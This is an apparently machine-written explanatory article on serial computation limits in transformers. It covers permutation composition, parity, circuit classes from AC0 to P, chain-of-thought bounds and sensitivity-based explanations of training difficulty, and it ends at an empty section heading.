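# Serial benchmark tasks for transformers: parity, permutation composition, circuit evaluation and graph connectivity

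## What makes a task serial for a transformer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, takes in a whole text at once, passes it through a fixed stack of layers and produces the next piece of text. Many computations instead run in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Researchers test how well transformers perform such computations using a few small artificial tasks: deciding whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones (parity), combining a sequence of rearrangements (permutation composition), working out the output of a network of logic gates (circuit evaluation), and deciding whether a path joins two points of a network (graph connectivity). They train models on these tasks with and without room to write down intermediate results.

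Permutation composition is the easiest of these tasks to picture. Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time, n times in all. Given the list of swaps, the model must output the final position of each cup. The solution for four swaps is as follows.

| Step | Positions that change places | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
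| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters. If the second swap came first, the row after two steps would be C A B D E. A person can follow the swaps by remembering the current row and updating it after each one, which researchers call state tracking. This takes very little memory, because five cups have only 120 possible orders. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses the puzzle as a general model of state tracking because many other state-tracking problems can be translated into it.

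### Layers, forward passes and intermediate tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens, short units such as words or parts of words. Here, one swap could be one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each layer then computes a new vector at every position. First, attention mixes in information from other positions (only earlier ones in models that generate text), then a small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and the number of layers is the model's *depth*.

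A transformer layer can process all positions at the same time, but it computes its vectors only from those of the layer below. A chain of results in which each depends on the last can therefore have at most as many steps as the model has layers. A longer list of swaps gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers. If a model applied one swap per layer, it would need 50 layers to compute the row after 50 swaps, and a 12-layer model could apply only the first 12.

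A transformer can get past this limit by feeding its output back in. It writes a token, appends it to its input and runs again, so the next pass starts at the bottom layer with the earlier result already available. The tokens a model writes between the question and the answer are *intermediate tokens*, also called a "chain of thought" or "scratchpad". In the cup puzzle, the model could write out the row after every swap, so no pass would have to apply more than one swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that depth limits the number of serial steps when there are no intermediate tokens, and that T intermediate tokens can raise the number to T.

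Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, consider a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. Processing the text in training takes 96 successive steps, while generating a text of that length takes 3,145,728. They also resolve an apparent contradiction in the literature, which describes the same transformer as both "not serial" and "serial". The first description assumes a fixed number of forward passes, while the second assumes a number that grows with the problem.

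A transformer can solve the puzzle in a single pass without applying the swaps one by one, because composition is associative. For four rearrangements a, b, c and d, (ab)(cd) gives the same result as applying them in turn. One layer can therefore combine neighbouring swaps in pairs before the position of any cup is known, the next layer can combine those pairs, and so on up a tree. Li, Guo and Andreas write a rearrangement as five digits, each giving the position to which one object moves. In their example, 42315 followed by 12534 gives 32514: the first object goes to position 4 and from there to position 3. For n swaps, the tree needs about log₂ n layers rather than n successive steps, so about 10 layers for 1,024 swaps and about 20 for a million. Whether another scheme could use a fixed number of layers for every n is a question in circuit complexity.

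### Circuits and the classes from AC0 to P

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that compute AND, OR or NOT on bits. The number of gates it contains is called its *size*. Its *depth* is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way from an input to the output. If every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures time and size measures hardware. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity theorists study how size and depth grow with n. Growth is "polynomial" if it is no faster than some fixed power of n.

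A single simple procedure must also be able to print every circuit in the family. Otherwise, a family could "solve" problems that no computer can solve by having the right answer built in at each input length, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*

| Class | What it allows | Is the next class strictly larger? |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size; AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Yes, by proof |
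| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when at least half their inputs are 1, so that the circuit can count | Conjecture |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log n; gates take at most two inputs | Conjecture |
| L | A sequential machine whose working memory grows like log n, enough for a few counters or pointers into the input | Conjecture |
| NL | The same memory, but the machine may guess, and the answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes | Conjecture |
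| P | A sequential machine that finishes in polynomial time | |

Each class contains the one above it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

The struck-through sign marks the only inclusion in the chain that has been proved strict. Parity is the standard example of a problem in TC0 but not in AC0. Most complexity theorists believe that the other inclusions are strict too, but nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P. Strobl and colleagues mention a problem that is provably outside TC0, computing the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products that resembles the determinant. But no one knows how to compute the permanent in polynomial time, so it doesn't separate any of the classes in this chain.

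The gap between TC0 and NC1 matters most for transformers, because a single forward pass of fixed depth stays inside TC0 under standard assumptions about numerical precision. If the two classes differ, no such model can solve the cup puzzle at every length. Models that store each number in a fixed number of bits are weaker. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that one forward pass of such a model stays inside AC0, and the puzzle lies outside AC0, so these models can't solve it at every length whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ. If the number of bits may grow like log n, the known limit is TC0, and the argument depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

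Two claims from late 2026 about circuits leave that assumption open. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply, and proving it settles none of the inclusions above. The other claim, from an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, is a new lower bound on the number of gates a Boolean circuit needs to detect a duplicate in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes it as awaiting independent verification. Even if the bound holds, a circuit can detect duplicates in constant depth by comparing all pairs at once, so the problem belongs to the lowest class in the chain.

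### Reduction and completeness

Because so few separations have been proved, theorists mostly compare problems with one another. A *reduction* from one problem to another translates every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. One reduction from parity to the cup puzzle replaces each 1 in the string with "swap positions 1 and 2" and each 0 with "leave the row alone". The string 1101 becomes swap, swap, leave, swap. Cup A, which starts in position 1, finishes in position 2 exactly when the number of ones is odd. The reduction translates each bit separately and needs almost no depth, so a constant-depth circuit for the cup puzzle would yield one for parity. No AC0 circuit computes parity, so none solves the cup puzzle, and this result does not depend on any conjecture.

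The translation has to be much weaker than the computations being compared. If it could count the ones itself, it could output a single swap for an odd count and an empty list for an even one, which would show nothing about how hard it is to compose long lists of swaps. In *Limits to Parallel Computation*, the standard reference on problems that are hard to parallelize, Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) likewise explain that a reduction is evidence about parallel difficulty only if the reduction itself runs fast in parallel.

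A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Permutation composition on five objects is complete for NC1, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s, and circuit evaluation is complete for P. A TC0 circuit for permutation composition would therefore put all of NC1 in TC0, so if the two classes differ, no such circuit exists. Every failed attempt to find a TC0 circuit for any NC1-complete problem is thus evidence that permutation composition doesn't have one.

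### Two meanings of "inherently serial"

Papers on transformers use "inherently serial" for two degrees of difficulty. Li, Liu and colleagues apply it to problems that constant-depth computation apparently cannot solve, including permutation composition, even though a tree of depth log n can solve that problem.

Classical parallel computing has a stricter definition of a serial problem. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem feasible if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in polynomial time, and highly parallel if they can do so in polylogarithmic time, meaning some fixed power of log n. A problem is inherently sequential if it is feasible but not highly parallel. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues use essentially this definition, stated for circuits of polylogarithmic depth, and say that composing permutations of five objects is serial only "in a weaker, logarithmic sense".

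For an input of about a million items, log n is about 20 and its square is about 400. A problem solvable in 400 parallel steps is easy to parallelise by the classical standard, but it may already be too deep for a transformer with 96 layers and no intermediate tokens. Permutation composition and graph connectivity are both in this position. Permutation composition needs depth of about log n. Graph connectivity can be solved with logarithmic memory (with guessing, if the links have a direction), and circuits of depth proportional to the square of log n can simulate any computation that uses so little memory. Of the tasks introduced at the start, only circuit evaluation is believed to be serial in the classical sense.

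That belief is also unproved. Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no problem that anyone had proved inherently sequential, and proving this for even one would show that P is larger than the class of highly parallel problems. Both definitions also concern the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice, or solve them approximately, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge.

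### What a benchmark of this kind needs

The theory concerns worst-case difficulty, so test instances must be chosen carefully. A program must be able to generate unlimited instances, so that a model cannot rely on memorised examples, and it must avoid those that are easy for irrelevant reasons. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a version of the swap task in which five variables each hold a cat or a dog. Its generator never gives all five the same animal, because the swaps would then change nothing. Filmed material is harder to control. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) criticises the cup-game clips in an older video benchmark, the Perception Test, because some contain no swaps and others use cups that are transparent or look different from one another, so a viewer can find the object without tracking it.

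The task must also have an exact answer, so that scoring needs no judge and the score expected from guessing is known. With N cups, a guess at the position of one object is right one time in N, and the video models in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* scored close to that rate for two, three and four cups. A guess at the whole order of five cups is right one time in 120.

The length of the instances must be adjustable because complexity classes describe how the resources a task requires grow with input length. At any fixed length, a large enough model could in principle store every answer, and a 10-layer model could possibly handle 1,024 swaps by combining them pairwise in a tree. A failure at 20 swaps would therefore more likely reflect the model's training or size than a limit on what transformers can express. Measuring how accuracy changes as the list grows while the number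 of layers stays fixed is more informative. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with its HandSwap task, which adds more swaps to the shuffled-objects puzzle from BIG-bench, a public collection of language-model tests.

Finally, the experimenter should know the correct partial results, which in the cup puzzle are the arrangements after each swap. Li, Guo and Andreas train their models to predict the current arrangement at every position in the list, which gives a training signal and a check for each swap. A model can also write these arrangements as intermediate tokens and read them back. Comparing the two set-ups shows whether a model gains from seeing the partial results in training or from computing with them.

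## Why can a fixed number of layers not solve every task?

At each position in a transformer layer, attention computes a score for every position it can read, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax), and uses the weights to average the vectors. A feed-forward network then transforms the average. Proving that a fixed stack of layers is in TC0 requires showing that a constant number of gate levels can do all this arithmetic, however long the input is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gave such a proof for any attention function, including the softmax. Earlier proofs had covered only simplified kinds of attention.

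### From layers to threshold circuits

The proof assumes that the vector at each position takes up at most c log n bits, where c is a constant. That is enough to store the position's own number and a few pointers to other positions, but not a copy of the whole input.

A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can store its value for every input in a table. NOT gates supply the negated input bits, one AND gate per row detects that row's input, and one OR gate per output bit combines the rows where that bit is 1. The circuit has depth 3 no matter how complicated the function is. For 1,024 tokens and c = 1, the function takes 10 bits and its table has 1,024 rows.

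With such tables and a circuit for adding n numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal rebuild a layer as follows:

1. The score between two positions depends on two short vectors, so a table gives it in depth 3. Copies of the table handle all pairs of positions at once.
2. For each position, an addition circuit sums the n scores, which gives the number by which the softmax divides.
3. Another table divides each score by that sum and multiplies the matching vector by the result, again in depth 3.
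4. A second addition circuit sums the n weighted vectors.
5. The feed-forward network takes a fixed number of short vectors as input, so a last table of depth 3 can replace it.

If an addition circuit has depth s, one layer has depth 9 + 2s. A model with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the 3 is for converting tokens into vectors. The input length n doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer input makes the circuit larger but not deeper. For 1,024 tokens, the circuit needs a table of a million rows for each of a million pairs of positions.

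The bound is TC0 rather than AC0 because of the additions. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't add n numbers in constant depth. A classical construction does this for n integers of n bits each, using threshold gates, which compare the number of ones among their inputs with a fixed value. Merrill and Sabharwal apply it to floating-point numbers, which consist of leading digits and an exponent. They convert each number to a long integer, add the integers exactly, and cut the sum to the permitted number of digits.

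They also prove that a machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for each n, which allows a comparison with classes such as L and P.

For some kinds of model, the bound is exact. Li, Liu and colleagues study models with log precision whose vectors can grow polynomially with n and which can use a different network for each input length. These models can solve exactly the problems in TC0, so proving a tighter bound would require further restrictions on the model. In a related construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer with 2d layers evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d described in its input. It uses two layers for each level of gates, one to fetch each gate's inputs and one to count how many are 1.

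### How the ceiling depends on precision

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a sum is rounded once, at the end. Hardware usually rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The classical addition circuit regroups its inputs freely, so it can give a different result from the hardware.

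Rounding at every step turns a sum into a serial process. The running total is a state that each new number updates, as each swap updates the row of cups. A general process of this kind could be as hard as the cup puzzle, but Li, Liu and colleagues show that rounded addition is easier because it preserves order. If one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both and each is rounded. Adding the same block of numbers repeatedly can therefore only move the total in one direction until it stops changing, so the total can't cycle. Parity, the standard function outside AC0, needs a state that flips back and forth, which is a cycle. At constant precision, where the number of possible totals is fixed, AC0 circuits can simulate any process without such cycles.

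The depth of those circuits depends on the number of possible totals, so the argument fails once precision grows with n. Li, Liu and colleagues gave a different argument for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. Adding two fixed-point numbers causes no rounding unless the sum passes the largest or smallest storable value, in which case it is capped at that limit. A threshold circuit can compute all the running totals in parallel while ignoring the limits, use them to find the last step at which the capped total was at a limit, and add exactly from there.

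| Bits per number | When the sum is rounded | Ceiling for one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | After each addition | AC0 |
| About log n, fixed-point | After each addition | TC0 |
| About log n, floating-point | Once, at the end | TC0 |
| About log n, floating-point | After each addition | Left open by Li, Liu and colleagues in 2024 |

The open case includes numbers with only a constant number of exponent bits. It matters because practical models use floating-point numbers.

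AC0, the ceiling for constant precision, is a poor guide to practical models at ordinary input lengths, even though they also store numbers in a fixed 16 or 32 bits. GPT-3's input length is 2,048, which has a base-2 logarithm of 11, so 16 bits are more than log n. Li, Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, in which 16-bit models learned to add numbers modulo 2 and modulo 7 although no AC0 circuit can do so at every length. Constant precision becomes a limitation on much longer inputs. Strobl and colleagues cite an argument that attention then can't spread evenly over the input, because the weights all round to zero. With 8 binary digits after the point, for example, this happens beyond 512 positions.

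### Why logarithmically many intermediate tokens add nothing

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that letting a transformer with a fixed number of layers write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n does not raise the upper bound on what it can compute. Their circuit tries every possible string of intermediate tokens at once. If the model writes T tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 2^T strings. For each string, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. These checks can run in parallel because the string already supplies all the tokens. Exactly one string passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it.

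With T = log₂ n there are n strings, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth. For 1,024 input tokens and 10 intermediate tokens, it needs 1,024 branches. A larger vocabulary doesn't change the conclusion, because even 30,000 possible tokens give roughly n^15 branches, which is enormous but still polynomial. With n intermediate tokens, the number of branches is exponential, so the argument no longer works.

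### What the bound leaves open

The TC0 bound applies to a fixed model design as input length grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may easily solve problems outside TC0 when inputs are short. Any real model has a maximum input length, and the theorem does not rule out correct answers at every length up to that maximum. Strobl and colleagues explain that theorists still study unbounded lengths because a fixed maximum would make every problem finite and erase most differences between complexity classes. They add that the maximum length in practice keeps growing.

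The bound is also a worst-case statement. If a task lies outside TC0, every fixed stack of layers gets some inputs wrong at some lengths, but the theorem doesn't establish whether those errors are rare or common. The bound doesn't cover training either, so a model may still fail to learn a task inside TC0.

As with the cup puzzle, the bound rules out connectivity in undirected graphs and circuit evaluation only if a conjecture holds. TC0 must be smaller than L for connectivity, and smaller than P for circuit evaluation. Both assumptions are weaker than the one for the cup puzzle, because if TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from the larger classes L and P, but the converse doesn't follow. The case against a shallow solution is therefore safer for circuit evaluation than for the cup puzzle.

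Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a transformer trained on a problem generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would be some evidence that the problem lies in TC0. The evidence would be weak, since a model that combines permutations in a tree could also be perfect until the inputs became too long for its number of layers.

### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on multi-layer models without assuming anything about circuit classes. The task is *sequential function composition*, in which the prompt contains L functions, each written as a table. The value found in one table and a coordinate supplied by the final token, the query, together determine where to look in the next table. The model must output the value from the last table.

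The theorem covers decoders, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions. The prompt lists the tables in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, with the query at the end. The feed-forward networks may compute any function at all, so the limit comes entirely from how much information attention can carry. If a model has H attention heads per layer, each of dimension d, and stores numbers in p bits, then L layers cannot solve the task for L functions whenever

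H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

A transformer with a fixed number L of layers can solve the task only if the product of its heads, dimension and precision grows like a power of n. With L + 1 layers, it needs a number of parameters that grows only like a power of log n. The result holds for L up to roughly log log n.

The proof counts communicated bits rather than circuit gates. In each layer, a token receives at most 2Hdp bits from any block of earlier tokens, and the earlier tokens receive nothing back. The last table the model needs comes first in the prompt, so the positions holding it receive no information about which entry will matter. By induction over the layers, Chen and colleagues construct a large set of tables that all result in the same messages to the later positions. Two of these tables have different answers to some query, but the model gives the same answer for both, so it gets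 one wrong. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had used a similar communication argument for a single layer composing two functions.

The required width is tiny at realistic prompt lengths. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. For a model with 64 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 131,072, or 2^17. With two such layers, the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 2^4,352 tokens. Like the TC0 bound, it describes growth and doesn't predict where an existing model fails.

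The theorem also doesn't settle the cup puzzle. Sequential function composition uses a few functions with very large tables, while the cup puzzle uses many functions on five objects. For any fixed L, a decoder with L + 1 layers solves the composition task, so the task is in TC0. The theorem separates each depth from the next at limited width, whereas the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ would, if true, rule out every fixed depth for the cup puzzle.

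The limit applies only to decoders. In an encoder, every position can read every other, and about log L layers are enough for the same task. Proving a comparable limit for encoders would require new limits on threshold circuits. Simulating even one attention layer takes at least about n² wires, while the best known lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits are only slightly above n wires. Chen and colleagues note that a better bound would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

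A single layer can also solve the composition task with few parameters if it writes L intermediate tokens. This is compatible with the result that logarithmically many intermediate tokens don't enlarge the class of problems fixed-depth models can solve, because they can still greatly reduce the width or depth a particular model needs.

### Measuring the depth of a particular model

Neither theorem assigns a number to an existing model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose such a number to measure how much step-by-step computation a language model can do without writing anything that a person could read and check.

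The depth of a network here means the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Certain points in the computation are marked as interpretable, and *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one such point and the next. For an ordinary transformer the interpretable points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

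Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute upper bounds on its depth from the network's structure. Since gates take at most two inputs, adding k numbers takes about log₂ k levels. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths, the bounds are 4,490 for the 1B model, 6,206 for 4B, 8,754 for 12B and 11,662 for 27B. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for T tokens, so doubling the input adds only 20 levels. This logarithmic growth is consistent with the constant depth of TC0 circuits, whose gates can take all the inputs at once.

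An automated calculator gives figures about 28% higher than the hand calculations. It gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The mixture-of-experts model had 11 billion active parameters and a 512-token input, while the Gemma figure is for the maximum input length. According to the hand-derived formula for Gemma, input length explains little of the gap, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

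Changes to the architecture matter more. L is the number of layers, D is the size of the vectors, and T is the number of tokens.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L(log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent blocks, which pass a state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds back K unreadable vectors instead of tokens | L · K(log T + log D) |
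| Model with unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The measure depends on a judgement about what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't define precisely. The figures are also upper limits on depth, counted in elementary operations, and a model may use far less. A tree can compose a million permutations in about 20 rounds, each only a few gates deep, which fits easily within 4,490 levels. A bound of that size therefore can't rule out a model solving the cup puzzle at any practical length.

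## Is parity a serial task?

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The string 10110011 contains five, so the answer is odd. The most natural procedure is to read the bits from left to right, flipping one bit of memory at every 1. These steps aren't necessary, because the order of the bits doesn't affect the answer. It is enough to count the ones and check whether the count is odd. This is why parity is in TC0, and a transformer with two layers can compute it too. Parity is therefore not a serial task in the sense of needing more depth as the input grows.

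*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long inputs, although solutions exist. Theorists first looked for the cause in what transformers can express, and later in how training searches for a solution.

### Counting with two layers

David Rumelhart and colleagues described a small network for parity in 1986. Its first layer has as many threshold units as there are input bits, and unit i outputs 1 if the input contains at least i ones. For 10110011, the eight units output 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The second layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered units, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The result is 1 for any odd count of ones and 0 for any even count. A longer string needs more units, but two layers are still enough.

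A transformer uses the same feed-forward network at every input length, so it can't add units for longer strings. It does gain positions, however, and Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, let the positions do the work of the units. They put a special token at position 0 and read the answer from its final vector. Eight bits thus make n = 9 tokens. With k standing for the number of ones, their transformer works as follows:

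1. In the first layer, attention gives all nine tokens equal weight. The average is k/n, here 5/9.
2. Each position i also carries the number i/n. The feed-forward network compares it with k/n and outputs 1/n where i = k and 0 everywhere else. It does so by computing max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) and dividing by n. The expression is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 at position 5, and 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 at position 4. Only position 5 ends up with a mark.
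3. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The model subtracts the second head's result from the first. The mark is at an odd position, so the difference is positive and the answer is "odd".

The model gives the right answer, but by a small margin. A free constant sets how strongly the two heads weight their positions. If it equals 1, the difference in step 3 is about 0.021, which the output function turns into a probability of 0.505 for "odd". Changing one of the ones to a zero moves the mark to position 4 and lowers the probability to 0.496. For 999 bits, the difference is only about 0.0000015, but its sign is still correct. Chiang and Cholak implemented the model and measured perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

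The number i/n depends on the length of the whole input, which is unavailable at most positions in a model that processes its input from left to right. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence with three layers, but every position must be able to attend to every other. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses four layers and removes that requirement too. Its model puts nearly all its attention on the position whose index equals the number of ones, then determines whether that position is odd or even. This works only if ones are a small share of the string, so the first layer splits the input into a fixed number of interleaved strings, and the last layer combines their parities.

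Some of the position codes in this construction grow like the tenth power of the position. This growth is polynomial, as the theory requires, but it produces values around 10^30 at position 1,000. The largest number the common half-precision format can represent is 65,504, which the tenth power exceeds at position 4. The construction settles what transformers can express, but it probably doesn't describe what they learn.

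### Why AND, OR and NOT gates are not enough

The gates of an AC0 circuit can't count, so the circuit needs many of them to compute parity. The simplest such circuit feeds a layer of AND gates into one OR gate. Each AND gate must check every bit of the string. If it skipped one, flipping that bit would change the parity but leave the gate's output at 1. An AND gate that checks every bit accepts exactly one string, so the circuit needs a gate for each string with an odd number of ones, which is 128 gates for 8 bits and about 9 × 10^18 for 64 bits.

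Adding levels reduces the number of gates needed to compute parity, but no constant number of levels makes it polynomial. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved this in the early 1980s, and Miklós Ajtai did so independently. The standard argument sets most of the input bits to random values and leaves the rest free. Large AND gates then almost certainly receive a 0, and large OR gates a 1, which makes them constant. The remaining gates depend on few free bits, so an OR of small ANDs can be rewritten as an AND of small ORs, which merges with the level above and makes the circuit one level shallower. After a fixed number of rounds, the output depends on only a few of the free bits. But parity still depends on all of them, so the circuit must give the wrong answer on some input. Johan Håstad later strengthened the result by showing that a circuit of depth d needs a number of gates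 exponential in n^(1/(d − 1)).

The bound also applies to transformers with constant precision, because their forward pass is in AC0. For example, Chiang and Cholak's construction needs the average k/n to take a different value for every possible count k. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so on strings much longer than that, the model can't tell some counts apart. The theorem also rules out every other method at constant precision, but it can't explain why a model fails on 40 bits.

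### From expressing parity to learning it

Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) was among the first papers to study whether transformers can compute parity. One result covers a simplified model in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. Hahn used random restrictions, as in the circuit proofs, to show that no fixed number of such layers computes parity. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, later work placed all these simplified models in AC0.

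Hahn's other result covers ordinary softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. In a string of length n, changing one symbol then changes the model's output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Since flipping one bit always reverses the parity, the model's outputs for "odd" and "even" strings get closer as strings get longer. The model's cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises low confidence in the right answer, approaches 1 bit per string, the same as if it gave each answer a probability of one half.

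Chiang and Cholak showed that this result limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy, so it doesn't prove that transformers can't compute parity. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.505 is still always right. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed variance, can also raise the confidence by amplifying small differences, which brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired. This works only without the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant, the cross-entropy improves but still rises with input length.

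Hahn's 1/n result also applies to a much easier task, reporting the first bit of a string. Transformers learn that task well, so the shrinking influence of single inputs can't explain why parity is harder.

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to learn parity, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as the exact solution they had built. They tried many other settings, which also failed. They then took the exact solution and varied the single weight that computes k/n. The model was perfect when this weight had its correct value of 1. Close to 1, the loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent, which moves each parameter in the direction that locally lowers the loss, would have little chance of finding the right value. The loss changes this fast because a small error in the weight can turn an even count into an odd one. With 100 ones in the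 string, a weight of 1.01 gives a count of 101 and the wrong answer, and with 1,000 ones, a weight of 1.001 is enough to cause the same mistake.

### Sensitivity and steep minima

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) showed that this fragility isn't limited to one construction and explained it in terms of *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n.

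| Task on 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Growth with length n |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | n |
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | About 8 | √n |
| Report the first bit | 1 | Constant |

Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because flipping any of its n input bits changes the answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used this to prove that a transformer needs more than one layer to compute parity at every length. In a one-layer model, each number that attention delivers to the final position is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits. The rest of the model has a fixed size, so its answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of such functions to √n, up to logarithmic factors, which is too low for parity. The proof holds even with unlimited numerical precision.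 Chiang and Cholak's construction computes parity with two layers.

With more layers, high sensitivity makes a solution brittle instead of impossible. Hahn and Rofin measure brittleness as *sharpness*, the average squared change in a model's output when all its parameters are moved a small distance in a random direction. In a model that computes a function exactly, the sharpness on long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that vanishes as the model's vectors get wider. For parity this ratio is 1. With the two answers written as 1 and −1, that equals the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. Sharpness reaches this level on long enough inputs, however small the distance. For majority and for the first bit, the ratio falls towards zero as n grows.

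Layer normalization causes this effect. Attention dilutes each bit's influence to about 1/n, so a later part of the model has to amplify it. Layer normalization amplifies strongly only when the numbers in a vector are almost equal. A small random change to the parameters makes those numbers less equal, which greatly reduces the amplification and, with it, the model's sensitivity. Solutions to parity are therefore isolated among models that compute much less sensitive functions, and gradient descent gets little guidance towards them. The theorem assumes that the model uses layer normalization and that its parameters and position codes stay bounded, so it doesn't apply to the four-layer construction, which has huge position codes and no layer normalization.

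To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, at fixed lengths from 4 to 30 and from ten random starting points each. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Averaged over 39 successful runs at 25 bits, sharpness jumped as the loss dropped to zero. The experiment shows that transformers can learn parity on short strings, but not how often training succeeds, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed.

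The same bias appears when the training data don't fully determine the function. Hahn and Rofin chose random functions of 10 bits and trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The functions the models learned, extended to the remaining strings, were less sensitive than the true ones. On parity, this bias would also hurt length generalization. A model slightly off the exact solution may be correct at the lengths it was trained on, but it must fail on long enough strings.

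The theory covers only encoders in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. Still, it accounts for a contrast between transformers and recurrent networks that bounds on expressive power don't explain: recurrent networks, which update a state bit by bit, learn parity easily and remain correct on longer strings.

High sensitivity also doesn't imply that a task needs depth. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* lists other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to n, including multiplication and finding the median, which are in TC0, and graph connectivity, which is conjectured to lie outside it.

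### What intermediate tokens change for full parity

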